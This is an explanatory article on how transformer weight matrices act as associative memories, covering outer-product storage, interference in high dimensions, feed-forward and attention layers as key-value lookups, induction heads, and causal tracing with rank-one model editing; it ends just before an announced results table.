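# Transformer weight matrices as associative memories: how gradient descent writes and retrieves stored knowledge

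## What does it mean for a matrix to store an association?

An associative memory returns one item when given another item linked to it. The term comes from psychology. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who sees a picture of a strawberry and recalls its smell and taste. The simplest mathematical version is a single matrix, a rectangular grid of numbers. If the matrix stores the link between France and Paris, multiplying it by a vector that stands for France gives a vector that points towards the one for Paris. Engineers and brain theorists worked out this construction around 1970. It is also relevant to transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, because nearly all of their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are in matrices. Researchers now use the construction to explain how those weights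 store facts.

### The parts of a transformer

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. These models predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The network represents each token as an embedding, a vector of d numbers. In large models, the embedding dimension d is in the thousands.

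The residual stream is a running sum that starts with the embedding at each position in the text. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back. By the upper layers, the vector at one position is therefore a sum that includes the token's embedding, the output of each layer so far, and often a vector that marks the position.

Attention layers carry information from one position to another. For the current position, each attention head in the layer scores that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes vectors from those positions in those proportions. The key-query matrix determines where the head attends, and the output-value matrix determines what it writes into the stream from there. Each is a product of weight matrices. A feed-forward layer, or MLP, handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector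 by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by another matrix.

At the top of the network, every token j in the vocabulary has an output embedding u_j. The dot product of u_j with the final vector is that token's output score. The softmax function turns scores s_j into probabilities:

p_j = exp(s_j) / (sum over k of exp(s_k))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With these scores, the loss is 0.41 if that token had the highest score and 2.41 if it had the lowest. Gradient descent then changes the weights in small steps that reduce the average loss.

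### Storing pairs as outer products

Take an input embedding e and an output embedding u. Their outer product, u e^T, is the matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of u times the b-th number of e. Multiplying it by any vector x gives

(u e^T) x = (e · x) u

The matrix ueᵀ stores one association, from e to u. Multiplying it by an input x gives (e · x)u, which is u scaled by the dot product of e and x. If e has length one and x equals e, the result is u. If x is perpendicular to e, the result is zero.

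To hold many associations, add up many outer products:

W = sum over i, j of a_ij u_j e_i^T

The number a_ij is the strength of the link from input i to output j, and it is zero for most pairs if each input has one correct output. When all the stored pairs have equal weight, W is a Hebbian sum, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections between neurons grow stronger when the neurons are active together.

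To read the memory, we multiply W by the input embedding e_i and compare the result with every output embedding u_j. The score of output j for input i is u_j^T W e_i, and the memory returns the output with the highest score. The margin is the correct output's score minus the highest incorrect score, so retrieval succeeds when the margin is positive. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) point out in *Birth of a Transformer* that transformers also repeatedly reduce long vectors to single numbers by taking their inner products with other vectors. Attention scores and output scores both have this form.

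If all the embeddings have length one and are perpendicular to each other, the score of output j for input i is a_ij and the memory makes no mistakes. In the simplest case, one-hot embeddings, each token has its own coordinate and W is a lookup table with one column per input. But a space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), which treats a layer of an image-generating network as a memory of this kind, notes that a new pair leaves the old ones unchanged only if its input vector is perpendicular to all the earlier input vectors. A matrix with N columns can therefore store at most N pairs without disturbing earlier ones. Likewise, in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), one-hot embeddings allow at most d associations. Language models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens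 or more, and they recall far more facts than that, so their embeddings have to overlap.

Overlap has a price. Suppose the memory holds n pairs (e_k, u_k), all with weight one. Then

u_j^T W e_i = sum over k of (u_j · u_k)(e_k · e_i)

For the correct output, j = i, the term with k = i equals one, and this term is the signal. Every other stored pair adds a term that would be zero if the embeddings were perpendicular. These terms are interference, the change that one stored association causes in the scores of another. Interference can raise or lower a score, so it does not always hurt.

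### Why random vectors make good addresses

Heavy overlap between embeddings would cause enough interference to ruin the scheme, but in high dimensions even random embeddings typically overlap very little. If we draw each coordinate of two d-dimensional vectors independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/d, each vector has length close to one. Their dot product is a sum of d terms, each the product of two independent coordinates, with mean zero and variance 1/d². The variances add up to 1/d, so the dot product has a typical size of 1/sqrt(d).

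The typical overlap between two random unit vectors is 0.71 in two dimensions, which is too large for them to serve as separate addresses. In 10,000 dimensions it is 0.01, and the angle between them is typically within about half a degree of a right angle. There can also be many more nearly perpendicular vectors than dimensions. Among a million random vectors in 10,000 dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is only about 0.07.

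The same arithmetic gives the size of the interference. For a wrong output, most terms in the sum above multiply two small overlaps, one between outputs and one between inputs, so each term is about 1/d in size. Their signs are random, so n of them add up to roughly sqrt(n)/d. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same estimate. With d = 1,000 and 10,000 stored pairs, a typical wrong score is about 0.1, while the correct score is near one. How large n can grow depends on the largest wrong score, since a single one above the correct score produces a wrong answer. Storing more associations than the space has dimensions, by letting them overlap slightly, is called superposition.

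Near-orthogonality also helps when the input comes from the residual stream, where an input embedding is usually added to other vectors. If the stream holds e_i plus a position vector p, then because W is linear, W(e_i + p) = W e_i + W p, and W p is close to zero as long as p is nearly perpendicular to every stored input. Linearity is also a limitation, as Bietti and colleagues acknowledge. A linear memory always maps e_i + e_j to W e_i + W e_j, so the network needs a nonlinearity to give the combination of tokens i and j an output of its own.

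All of this assumes, as much of the theory does, that the embeddings stay fixed while W changes. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) gives the usual reason, that fixing them isolates storage and retrieval from the rest of the architecture. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* adds that the whole network shares the embeddings, so training cannot tailor them to one matrix's narrow task. That argument is reasonable for a single matrix but weaker for the network as a whole, which does train its embeddings, and trained embeddings of related words overlap much more than random vectors would.

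### Three pairs in two dimensions

A small example, easy to check by hand, shows interference at its worst. Let d = 2 and store three pairs:

- e_1 = (1, 0) with u_1 = (1, 0)
- e_2 = (0, 1) with u_2 = (0, 1)
- e_3 = (0.6, 0.8) with u_3 = (−0.6, −0.8)

All six vectors have length one. The inputs e_1 and e_2 are perpendicular, but e_3 overlaps with both, and its target output u_3 is −e_3. The Hebbian sum of the three outer products has first row (0.64, −0.48) and second row (−0.48, 0.36). The upper half of the table gives the scores for this matrix. The lower half gives the scores when the outer product of e_3 and u_3 has weight 1.1 and the other two still have weight one.

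| Weight of (e_3, u_3) | Input | Score of u_1 | Score of u_2 | Score of u_3 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e_1 | 0.64 | −0.48 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1 | e_2 | −0.48 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 1 | e_3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | e_1 | 0.604 | −0.528 | 0.06 | 0.544 |
| 1.1 | e_2 | −0.528 | 0.296 | 0.08 | 0.216 |
| 1.1 | e_3 | −0.06 | −0.08 | 0.1 | 0.16 |

With equal weights, e_1 and e_2 retrieve their partners, but e_3 gets a score of zero for every output. Its score for u_3 includes a signal of 1, but the pairs (e_1, u_1) and (e_2, u_2) contribute −0.36 and −0.64, which cancel the signal exactly. If we raise the weight of (e_3, u_3) to 1.1, all three inputs retrieve the right output, though the margins for the other two pairs shrink. Any weight strictly between 1 and 1.25 works. Above 1.25, e_2 retrieves u_3 instead of u_2.

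So a matrix can hold more pairs than it has dimensions. Because e_3 equals 0.6 e_1 + 0.8 e_2, any matrix must send e_3 to the same mixture of its outputs for e_1 and e_2. A matrix that reproduced u_1 and u_2 exactly would therefore send e_3 to (0.6, 0.8), which points in the opposite direction from u_3. The three pairs fit only because retrieval by the highest score doesn't require exact reproduction. The output for e_1 is (0.604, −0.528), which is far from u_1 = (1, 0), but u_1 still scores highest among the three candidates.

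The example also shows that equal weights are not always best. The Hebbian sum gives every pair the same weight, regardless of how much interference affects it. Better weights depend on the whole set of stored pairs, and gradient descent can find them without anyone computing the overlaps first.

A positive margin means the correct output scores highest, but it does not guarantee that output a high probability. In the last row of the table, softmax turns the scores for e_3 into a probability of only 37 percent for u_3. Multiplying the whole matrix by 50 leaves every ranking unchanged and raises that probability to 99.95 percent. Larger weights therefore continue to reduce cross-entropy loss long after every answer is right.

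### Where the idea comes from

The earliest associative memory in electronics was Karl Steinbuch's "Lernmatrix" of 1961, according to *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026). In 1969 David Willshaw, Peter Buneman and Christopher Longuet-Higgins proposed the associative net, a grid of input lines crossing output lines with an on-off switch at each crossing. To store a pair of patterns, the net turns on every switch where an active input line meets an active output line. When the input pattern is presented again, an output line fires if it receives a pulse from every active input line. Their research had begun with holograms, which spread each image over the whole plate. Willshaw (1971), in *Models of Distributed Associative Memory*, calls such a store distributed, meaning that one location can help store several items, whereas each location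 in a local store is used for only one. The matrix W is distributed in this sense because a single entry generally combines contributions from many pairs.

Real-valued weights appeared in 1972. *Correlation Matrix Memories* (Kohonen, 1972) wrote the memory as a sum of outer products and showed that recall is perfect when the input vectors are perpendicular. Otherwise the stored pairs interfere with one another, which Kohonen called crosstalk. To classify patterns, Kohonen assigned each class an output element and chose the class with the largest output, an early form of retrieval by the highest score. *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory* (Anderson, 1972) derived the same matrix from a model of neurons. If each connection between two groups of neurons changes in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends, then presenting a stored pattern to the first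 group recalls its partner in the second, plus a calculable amount of noise.

These matrices mostly link one item to a different one, which is hetero-association. Auto-association links a pattern with itself. That sounds pointless, but as *Competitive learning to generate sparse representations for associative memory* (2023) explains, it lets the memory rebuild a whole pattern from a small part of it. The best-known model of this type is the network in Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*. Hopfield's illustration is a journal reference by Kramers and Wannier that an ideal memory would recover in full from the misspelt fragment "Vannier, (1941)". The weights are again a sum of outer products, each of a pattern with itself. But the output goes back in as input, and each neuron repeatedly switches on or off until the network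 settles, ideally on a stored pattern. (It can do this for about 0.14 random patterns per neuron, by the figure in Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*.)

Hopfield contrasted his network with the linear memories of the previous decade, in which a stimulus made of 0.6 parts S1 and 0.4 parts S2 produces a "generally meaningless" blend of the two outputs in the same proportions. That criticism is fair if the blend itself has to be the answer, but a transformer then makes a nonlinear choice from a fixed list of tokens. Factual recall also mostly involves linking one item to another, such as France to Paris, so the memories in a transformer's weights are more like the matrices of Kohonen and Anderson than like Hopfield's network.

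### Knowledge in the weights and information in the context

A language model can draw an answer from its weights or from its context window, the text it is processing. When asked for the capital of France, it has to rely on its weights, because the question doesn't contain the answer. If a story says that Anna's cat is called Miso and later breaks off at "Anna called her cat", the next word is in the context window. Bietti and colleagues built both cases into one artificial task. In their sequences, most characters follow one another with the same frequencies throughout the training data, but a few trigger characters have a successor that changes from sequence to sequence, which the model can only find by looking earlier in the sequence.

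The same mathematics can describe associations in the weights and in the context. In linear attention, a variant that leaves out the softmax, the layer adds up outer products of vectors that it computes from the text. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) analyses the result as an associative memory and finds the familiar limit. Once the text has more tokens than the address vectors have dimensions, those vectors can no longer all be perpendicular, and the associations can interfere. In attention, the vectors in each outer product are called "keys" and "values", and the same words often describe the two sides of an association in the weights. The matrix built from the context starts empty with each new text, whereas the keys and values stored in the weights come from training and are the same for every text.

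## How do feed-forward and attention layers act as memories?

Both main parts of a transformer layer work as lookups. In a feed-forward layer, each hidden neuron compares the incoming vector with one stored vector and adds a second stored vector to the output in proportion to the match. In an attention layer, one matrix holds pairs that determine which tokens a head attends to, and another holds pairs that determine what the head then writes. The description of the feed-forward layer is a rearrangement of its formula, so it is true even of random weights. Only experiments can show whether trained language models store facts in this form.

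### Stored keys and values in a feed-forward layer

Leaving out bias terms, a feed-forward layer computes

FF(x) = f(x K^T) V

Here x is the incoming vector, a row of d numbers. K and V are matrices with m rows and d columns, and f is a function that acts on each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The width m is typically 4d, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

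The product x K^T is a list of m numbers, one per hidden neuron. The r-th number is the dot product of x with k_r, the r-th row of K. The layer applies f to it, multiplies v_r, the r-th row of V, by the result, and adds everything up:

FF(x) = sum over r of f(k_r · x) v_r

Each feed-forward neuron stores a key k_r and a value v_r. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) call the number f(k_r · x) the neuron's memory coefficient. They also give the size of feed-forward layers as a reason to look for knowledge there, since each has about 8d² weights, compared with 4d² in an attention layer.

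If f were the identity function, the layer would reduce to the single matrix V^T K, which is the sum of the outer products v_r k_r^T. This is the linear memory of the previous section, with k_r as the input and v_r as the output. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) describes both cases with one formula, in which the memory returns a weighted combination of its stored values and the weights come from applying a function to the similarities between the input and the stored keys. In a linear memory, that function is the identity.

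A linear memory adds up the small errors from unrelated keys, but a nonlinear function can remove this interference. Bietti and colleagues consider neurons with a threshold b, so that the coefficient is f(k_r · x − b). With d = 1,000, the dot product of two unrelated unit vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.03. A ReLU neuron with a threshold of 0.2 therefore outputs zero for nearly all unrelated inputs, and 0.8 when the input equals its key.

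Many recent models, including the Llama family, use gated layers, in which each coefficient is a product of two matches:

FF(x) = sum over r of (g_r · x) swish(k_r · x) v_r

Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, call k_r the key and g_r a gate that strengthens or weakens the response to it. *MemoryLLM* (2026) swaps these names, taking the keys from the "up-projection", which in Llama-type models is the factor outside the swish. The formula is compatible with either naming, because a gated neuron matches its input against two vectors and adds a third to the output.

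### What the missing softmax changes

Neural memory networks, which are older than transformers, also use stored keys and values. Geva and colleagues point out that the two formulas differ only in that neural memory networks apply softmax to the match scores, while feed-forward layers apply ReLU. Suppose three stored keys match the input with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them coefficients of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while ReLU leaves them at 2, 1 and 0. If nothing matches and the scores are −1, −2 and −3, softmax gives the same coefficients, because it depends only on the differences between scores, but ReLU sets them all to zero.

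A softmax memory thus always returns an average of its stored values, even when no key matches well. A ReLU layer can return zero, which leaves the residual stream unchanged. Each key's ReLU coefficient is also independent of the other keys' scores. Adding a fourth key with a score of 2 lowers the first key's softmax coefficient from 0.67 to 0.40, but its ReLU coefficient stays at 2.

With softmax in place of ReLU, a feed-forward layer becomes attention over a fixed set of learned vectors that don't depend on the text. *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues, 2019) tested this resemblance by removing the feed-forward layers and adding such vectors to the attention layers, where they shared one softmax with the vectors from the context. On a character-level Wikipedia benchmark, the merged model with 114 million parameters matched a transformer with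 209 million. Without the learned vectors, it performed poorly. A version that kept separate feed-forward layers and only replaced their ReLU with softmax also did worse than the merged model, so the change to softmax alone does not explain the result.

Zhong and colleagues think normalization mainly helps keep training stable, and they consider the function that turns a match into a coefficient more important. For random keys and values, they estimate the ratio of squared noise to squared signal as n/d in a linear memory and n/(2d) with ReLU, which removes the half of the stray matches that are negative. The exponential function in attention suppresses stray matches far more. They suggest that feed-forward layers benefit from being less precise, because unrelated facts can then share neurons. Their evidence is an Anthropic experiment that replaced ReLU with a more selective function. Individual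 neurons became easier to interpret, but accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. This result fits the hypothesis but supports it only weakly, because it is a single comparison.

### One neuron per association, or all neurons for all of them

The formula assigns one key and one value to each neuron, but a neuron need not correspond to one association. Take a table of how often each character follows each other character. Bietti and colleagues store it in a single matrix:

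W = sum over i, j of log p(j | i) u_j e_i^T

The score of j after i is then about log p(j | i), and softmax turns this back into p(j | i). *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) stores the same table in a ReLU layer with one neuron per token. The key of neuron i is e_i, and its value is the sum over j of log p(j | i) u_j. In this version, we can find and delete the neuron for "q" with almost no change to the predictions after other characters.

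*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* gives a construction at the opposite extreme. Its keys start as random vectors, so no key resembles any particular embedding. The value of each neuron is a weighted sum of the correct outputs for all the inputs, and the weight of each output depends on how well its input matches that neuron's random key. With enough neurons, the layer as a whole computes approximately

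FF(x) ≈ sum over i of (e_i · x)^q u_(i)

where u_(i) is the correct output for input i and q is a whole number set by the construction. This is the Hebbian sum with every overlap raised to the power q. With q = 3, an overlap of 0.1 contributes only 0.001. Deleting one neuron weakens every association slightly and erases none.

In both constructions, the matrix V is a linear memory whose input is the list of hidden activations instead of an embedding. The memory is local if each token activates only its own neuron, which makes those lists one-hot, and distributed if each token activates many neurons. The language model that Geva and colleagues studied was closer to the distributed case. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron.

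### Attention stores where to look and what to write

Let x_t be the vector at the current position and x_s the vector at an earlier one. An attention head scores the earlier position as

x_s^T W_KQ x_t

where W_KQ is the key-query matrix. This has the same form as the score u_j^T W e_i of a linear memory. If W_KQ contains the outer product e_z e_q^T, a head at token q gives a high score to positions that hold token z. Softmax turns the scores into proportions a_s, and the head writes

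sum over s of a_s W_OV x_s

where W_OV is the output-value matrix. If W_OV contains u_j e_z^T, attending to z raises the output score of j.

The artificial task in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* shows the key-query matrix at work. Each prompt contains one subject and one relation, scattered among irrelevant noise tokens, and finishes with an end marker. At the end marker, the model must give the answer. The construction assigns some subjects and relations to each head and sets

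W_KQ = β × (sum over assigned tokens z of e_z e_end^T)

The assigned tokens score about β and the noise tokens about zero. The softmax exponentiates these scores, so attention depends strongly on the size of β. In a prompt of 100 tokens that includes one assigned token, that token gets 3 percent of the attention if β = 1 and 99.6 percent if β = 10.

A head can therefore fail by attending to the wrong token or by writing the wrong output for the right one. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) examines how many key-query dimensions a model needs to select the right tokens in any context, separately from how many associations it can store.

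### Random matrices as remappings

A matrix can be useful without storing anything. Let G be a d-by-d matrix of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/d, a common way to initialize a network. For any unit vector x, Gx has length close to one. For any unit vector y chosen independently of G, including y = x, the number y^T G x has variance 1/d, so its typical size is 1/sqrt(d), the same as the overlap between two random embeddings. Gx is therefore nearly perpendicular to x and to all the other embeddings. Bietti and colleagues call Gx a remapped embedding, and it works as a second address for the same token.

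Second addresses are useful when a head copies one token's embedding to another token's position. If the head copied the previous token's embedding unchanged, the residual stream at the second word would hold e_bites + e_dog for both "dog bites" and "bites dog". If the head instead remaps the copied embedding with a matrix G, the sums are e_bites + G e_dog and e_dog + G e_bites, which later layers can tell apart.

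In real transformers, each attention matrix is a product of two thinner ones, which pass the vectors through a smaller number of dimensions, d_h. Bietti and colleagues show that such a product can still store the same pairs. A thin random matrix keeps nearly perpendicular vectors nearly perpendicular if d_h is large enough.

### The induction head as three sets of stored pairs

An induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If the context has the form "a b ... a", it predicts b. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces the term to a 2021 paper by Elhage and others. The standard mechanism uses two attention layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that b and the second a initially share no information that could link them. The first layer has to mark b with a copy of the token before it, which the second layer can then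 match to the second a. A single layer can do the task only if its size grows with the length of the text. On the trigger-character task of Bietti and colleagues, two-layer transformers predicted the successor of a repeated trigger with at least 95 percent accuracy, while one-layer transformers reached about 55 percent.

The construction by Bietti and colleagues needs three sets of stored pairs. In the table, p_t is the vector that marks position t. G_1 is the remapping that the first layer applies to whatever it copies, and G_2 is the remapping in the second layer's value matrix.

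| Matrix | Stored input | Stored output | Sum of outer products |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, key-query | Position t | Position t − 1 | sum over t of p_(t−1) p_t^T |
| Second layer, key-query | Token k | Remapped copy of k | sum over k of (G_1 e_k) e_k^T |
| Second layer, output | Remapped token k | Output embedding of k | sum over k of u_k (G_2 e_k)^T |

Suppose a story has "cat" at position 5 and "Miso" at position 6, and breaks off after another "cat" at position 20.

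1. At position 6 the stream holds e_Miso + p_6. The first key-query matrix has no stored pair for e_Miso and maps p_6 to p_5, so the head attends to position 5. It copies "cat" from there, remapped, and the stream at position 6 now also contains G_1 e_cat.
2. At position 20 the stream contains e_cat. The second key-query matrix maps it to G_1 e_cat. Position 6 contains that vector, so the head attends to position 6.
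3. The value matrix turns e_Miso, which is also at position 6, into G_2 e_Miso. The output matrix maps this to u_Miso, and "Miso" gets the highest score.

The three matrices store generic pairs, such as "6 to 5" and "cat to the copy of cat", which work for any story. The pair (cat, Miso) exists only in the text.

Bietti and colleagues also trained a simplified network with fixed random embeddings and remappings. Its learned matrices came close to these three sums, and the output matrix was learned first. They found a further sign of stored pairs in an ordinary two-layer transformer. When the same few trigger characters appeared throughout training, the induction head worked only for those characters, but it worked for any repeated character when the triggers varied.

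The memory in the first row of the table needs a separate pair for every position. Wang and Sato note that after one idealized gradient step, the link from position t to position t − 1 has a strength of roughly 1/t, so late positions get weak links. They trained a network of this type on sequences of 256 tokens, and it failed to store most of the links beyond position 128. If a trigger first appears after position 128, the network can miss the pattern.

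Their remedy is to use relative positions, where a vector r_(−1) marks the token just before the current one. The first key-query matrix then becomes the sum over tokens k of r_(−1) e_k^T. Each token needs one pair, which works at every position, and the trained network stored over 90 percent of the pairs. But a token that never appeared in training has no pair, so the head doesn't work for it. With absolute positions, this first step doesn't depend on which token is at a given position.

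### When the input is a sum

In each step of the cat example, a matrix received a sum of several embeddings. A linear memory's output for a sum is the sum of its outputs for each embedding, and only one of these embeddings had a stored pair.

Answers from different layers add up in the same way. In the two-layer model that Wang and Sato analyse, the score of token v after token q is approximately

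log p(v | q) + τ × (share of earlier q's in the text that v followed)

The first term comes from the feed-forward layer and the second from the induction head, whose strength is τ. Suppose v follows q with probability 0.001 in the training data and w follows q with probability 0.5, but v has followed q every time in the current text. Then v outscores w only if τ is above 6.2.

Addition can combine a subject with a relation. In one construction from *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, which has no feed-forward layer, the output-value matrices map each token to the sum of all its possible answers. "France" maps to Paris and the euro, and "capital" maps to Paris and Tokyo. When these outputs are added, Paris scores 2, the euro and Tokyo score 1 each, and the yen scores 0. The construction divides the tokens among several heads because one head's matrices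 can store mappings for only about d_h tokens.

This relies on the paper's assumption that no two relations share an answer, which holds for capitals and currencies but not for places of birth and death. If Ada was born in Paris and died in London, and Ben was born in London and died in Paris, then each of the four tokens (Ada, Ben, birthplace and place of death) is associated with both cities, so the two cities tie on every question.

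Better weights in a linear memory cannot fix this. Let D(z) be the amount by which token z raises the score of Paris above that of London. The four facts require

- D(Ada) + D(birth) > 0 and D(Ben) + D(death) > 0
- D(Ada) + D(death) < 0 and D(Ben) + D(birth) < 0

The four inequalities can't all hold, because adding the two in the first line gives a positive total for the four numbers, while adding the two in the second line gives a negative total for the same numbers. More heads don't help as long as each token contributes a fixed amount, since the outputs of heads are also added. One token's contribution has to depend on the other token, which requires a nonlinearity.

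A feed-forward layer has one. In a second construction from the same paper, attention simply passes on the sum e_s + e_r of the subject and relation embeddings, and the feed-forward layer maps the sum to the answer. Suppose the layer stores the four sums as keys, with the right city as each value. The question about Ada's birthplace overlaps with its own key by about 2, with the keys for Ada's death and Ben's birth by 1 each, and with the key for Ben's death by 0. The answer then depends on what the layer does with these overlaps:

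| Function of the overlap | Score of Paris | Score of London |
|---|---|---|
| The overlap itself (linear) | 2 | 2 |
| Its square | 4 | 2 |
| ReLU(overlap − 1.5) | 0.5 | 0 |

The last row is the neuron-by-neuron solution, in which each neuron responds only when both parts of its fact are present. Bietti and colleagues describe a memory of this type for sets of embeddings. The middle row is the distributed solution with q = 2, where no neuron has to correspond to a single fact.

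A feed-forward layer can also recover any member of a fact from the other two. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a layer that does this from their sum, so France plus Paris gives "capital". The construction requires that no relation gives two subjects the same answer. It proves that such a layer exists, but it is far from efficient because it uses three neurons for every possible pair of subject and answer, or three million neurons for 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers.

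## What shows that trained language models store facts this way?

The idea that trained models store facts as associations combines three claims, and an experiment can support one without the others. The first, about form, is that trained keys respond to recognizable inputs and trained values raise the scores of suitable outputs. The second, about location, is that the weights behind a given fact are in particular layers, mostly feed-forward ones. The third, about separability, is that each fact has its own key-value pair, so an engineer could change the model's stored capital of France without affecting anything else. The evidence is strongest for form and weakest for separability.

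### What activates a neuron and what it predicts

Geva and colleagues ran the founding experiment in 2020 on a 16-layer model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They sampled 160 of the model's 65,536 feed-forward neurons, ten from each layer. For each sampled neuron, they computed the memory coefficient for every prefix of every training sentence and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

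The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65 and 80 percent of the fragments matched at least one pattern. One neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows. Shallow patterns, such as a shared last word, dominated layers 1 to 9, while patterns based on meaning were more common in higher layers.

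Geva and colleagues tested the values by multiplying each one by the output embeddings and taking the token with the highest score. They compared it with the token that followed the text fragment that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the match rate climbed to 3.5 percent. Chance would give 0.0004 percent, since the vocabulary has about 270,000 tokens. The link is therefore real, though the great majority of values fail the test even in the best layer.

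These results support the claim about form, at least for the upper layers. They don't show much about facts, because a final word or a topic is a pattern in text rather than a fact, and a neuron that responds to several unrelated patterns doesn't store just one pair. The students also saw only each neuron's strongest responses, and the experiment didn't include an untrained network for comparison.

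*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* made that comparison in 2025 on newer models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features, in the hope that each feature has a clear meaning. One test measures how accurately a classifier trained on the activations detects properties of a text, such as its sentiment. The table gives this accuracy for a middle layer in each of two models.

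| Model | Original neurons | Sparse autoencoder | Neurons of a random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.827 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.876 | 0.879 | 0.837 |

The original neurons do nearly as well as the purpose-built features, which supports reading the layer directly. But a network with random weights is only three or four points behind. Random neurons still respond differently to different words, and a classifier can apparently use those differences. A readable neuron is therefore weak evidence of stored knowledge. Stronger evidence requires changing something inside the model and observing whether its answer changes.

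### Tracing a fact through the network

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, the best-known intervention of this kind. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. In the clean run, the model answers normally, and the experimenters save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
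3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer.

The effect of that activation is the increase in the probability of the right answer from the second run to the third. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring an activation raised the probability to 0.4, that activation would account for 43 percent of the loss.

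Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

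In a further test, they restored an early layer but held the later feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values, and the early layer lost its effect. Holding the attention outputs fixed produced no such change. They concluded that the middle feed-forward layers recall properties of the subject while processing its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact.

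Tracing supports the claim about location, but only approximately. Hase and colleagues point out that in practice the method restores several neighbouring layers together, often five or ten. Tracing also measures activations, so it shows where information about the subject passes through the network, but only indirectly which weights supply it.

### Writing a fact with one outer product

Meng and colleagues then tried to write new facts into the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix W of a feed-forward layer as a linear memory of the kind Kohonen and Anderson described. In this memory, a stored key k is a list of m hidden activations.

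Suppose W already links keys k_i to values v_i, and we want to add the pair (k_*, v_*). ROME looks for the new matrix Ŵ that solves

minimize sum over i of |Ŵ k_i − v_i|², subject to Ŵ k_* = v_*

The old pairs should come out as accurately as possible, and the new pair exactly. If W was already the best fit to the old pairs, the solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹ k_*)^T

Λ = (v_* − W k_*) / (k_*^T C⁻¹ k_*)

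- The difference v_* − W k_* is the gap between the output we want and the current one. Dividing it by the number k_*^T C⁻¹ k_* gives Λ the right size to close the gap exactly.
- C is the sum over i of k_i k_i^T. It records which directions the keys commonly use. Nobody has a list of the stored keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the activations that Wikipedia text produces.
- C⁻¹ k_* is the new key with those common directions scaled down, so that the update has less effect on the keys that use them.

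The edit is called "rank-one" because it changes W by a single outer product. For any other key k, it shifts the output by Λ (k_*^T C⁻¹ k), which is the interference from the edit.

A small example shows the effect of C. Suppose the old keys are a hundred copies of (1, 0) and one copy of (0, 1), and the new key is (0.6, 0.8). A plain outer product with k_* would shift the output for the common key by 60 percent of the gap and the output for the rare key by 80 percent. Using C⁻¹ reduces the shift for the common key to 0.9 percent but increases the shift for the rare key to 124 percent.

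For the key k_*, ROME averages the hidden activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random openings. For the value v_*, it uses gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model give the new answer when the layer outputs that vector at the same token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "[subject] is a" close to what they were.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. An edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the true one. The last column of the table gives the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer is still more probable than the new one. Fine-tuning here means ordinary gradient descent on one layer.

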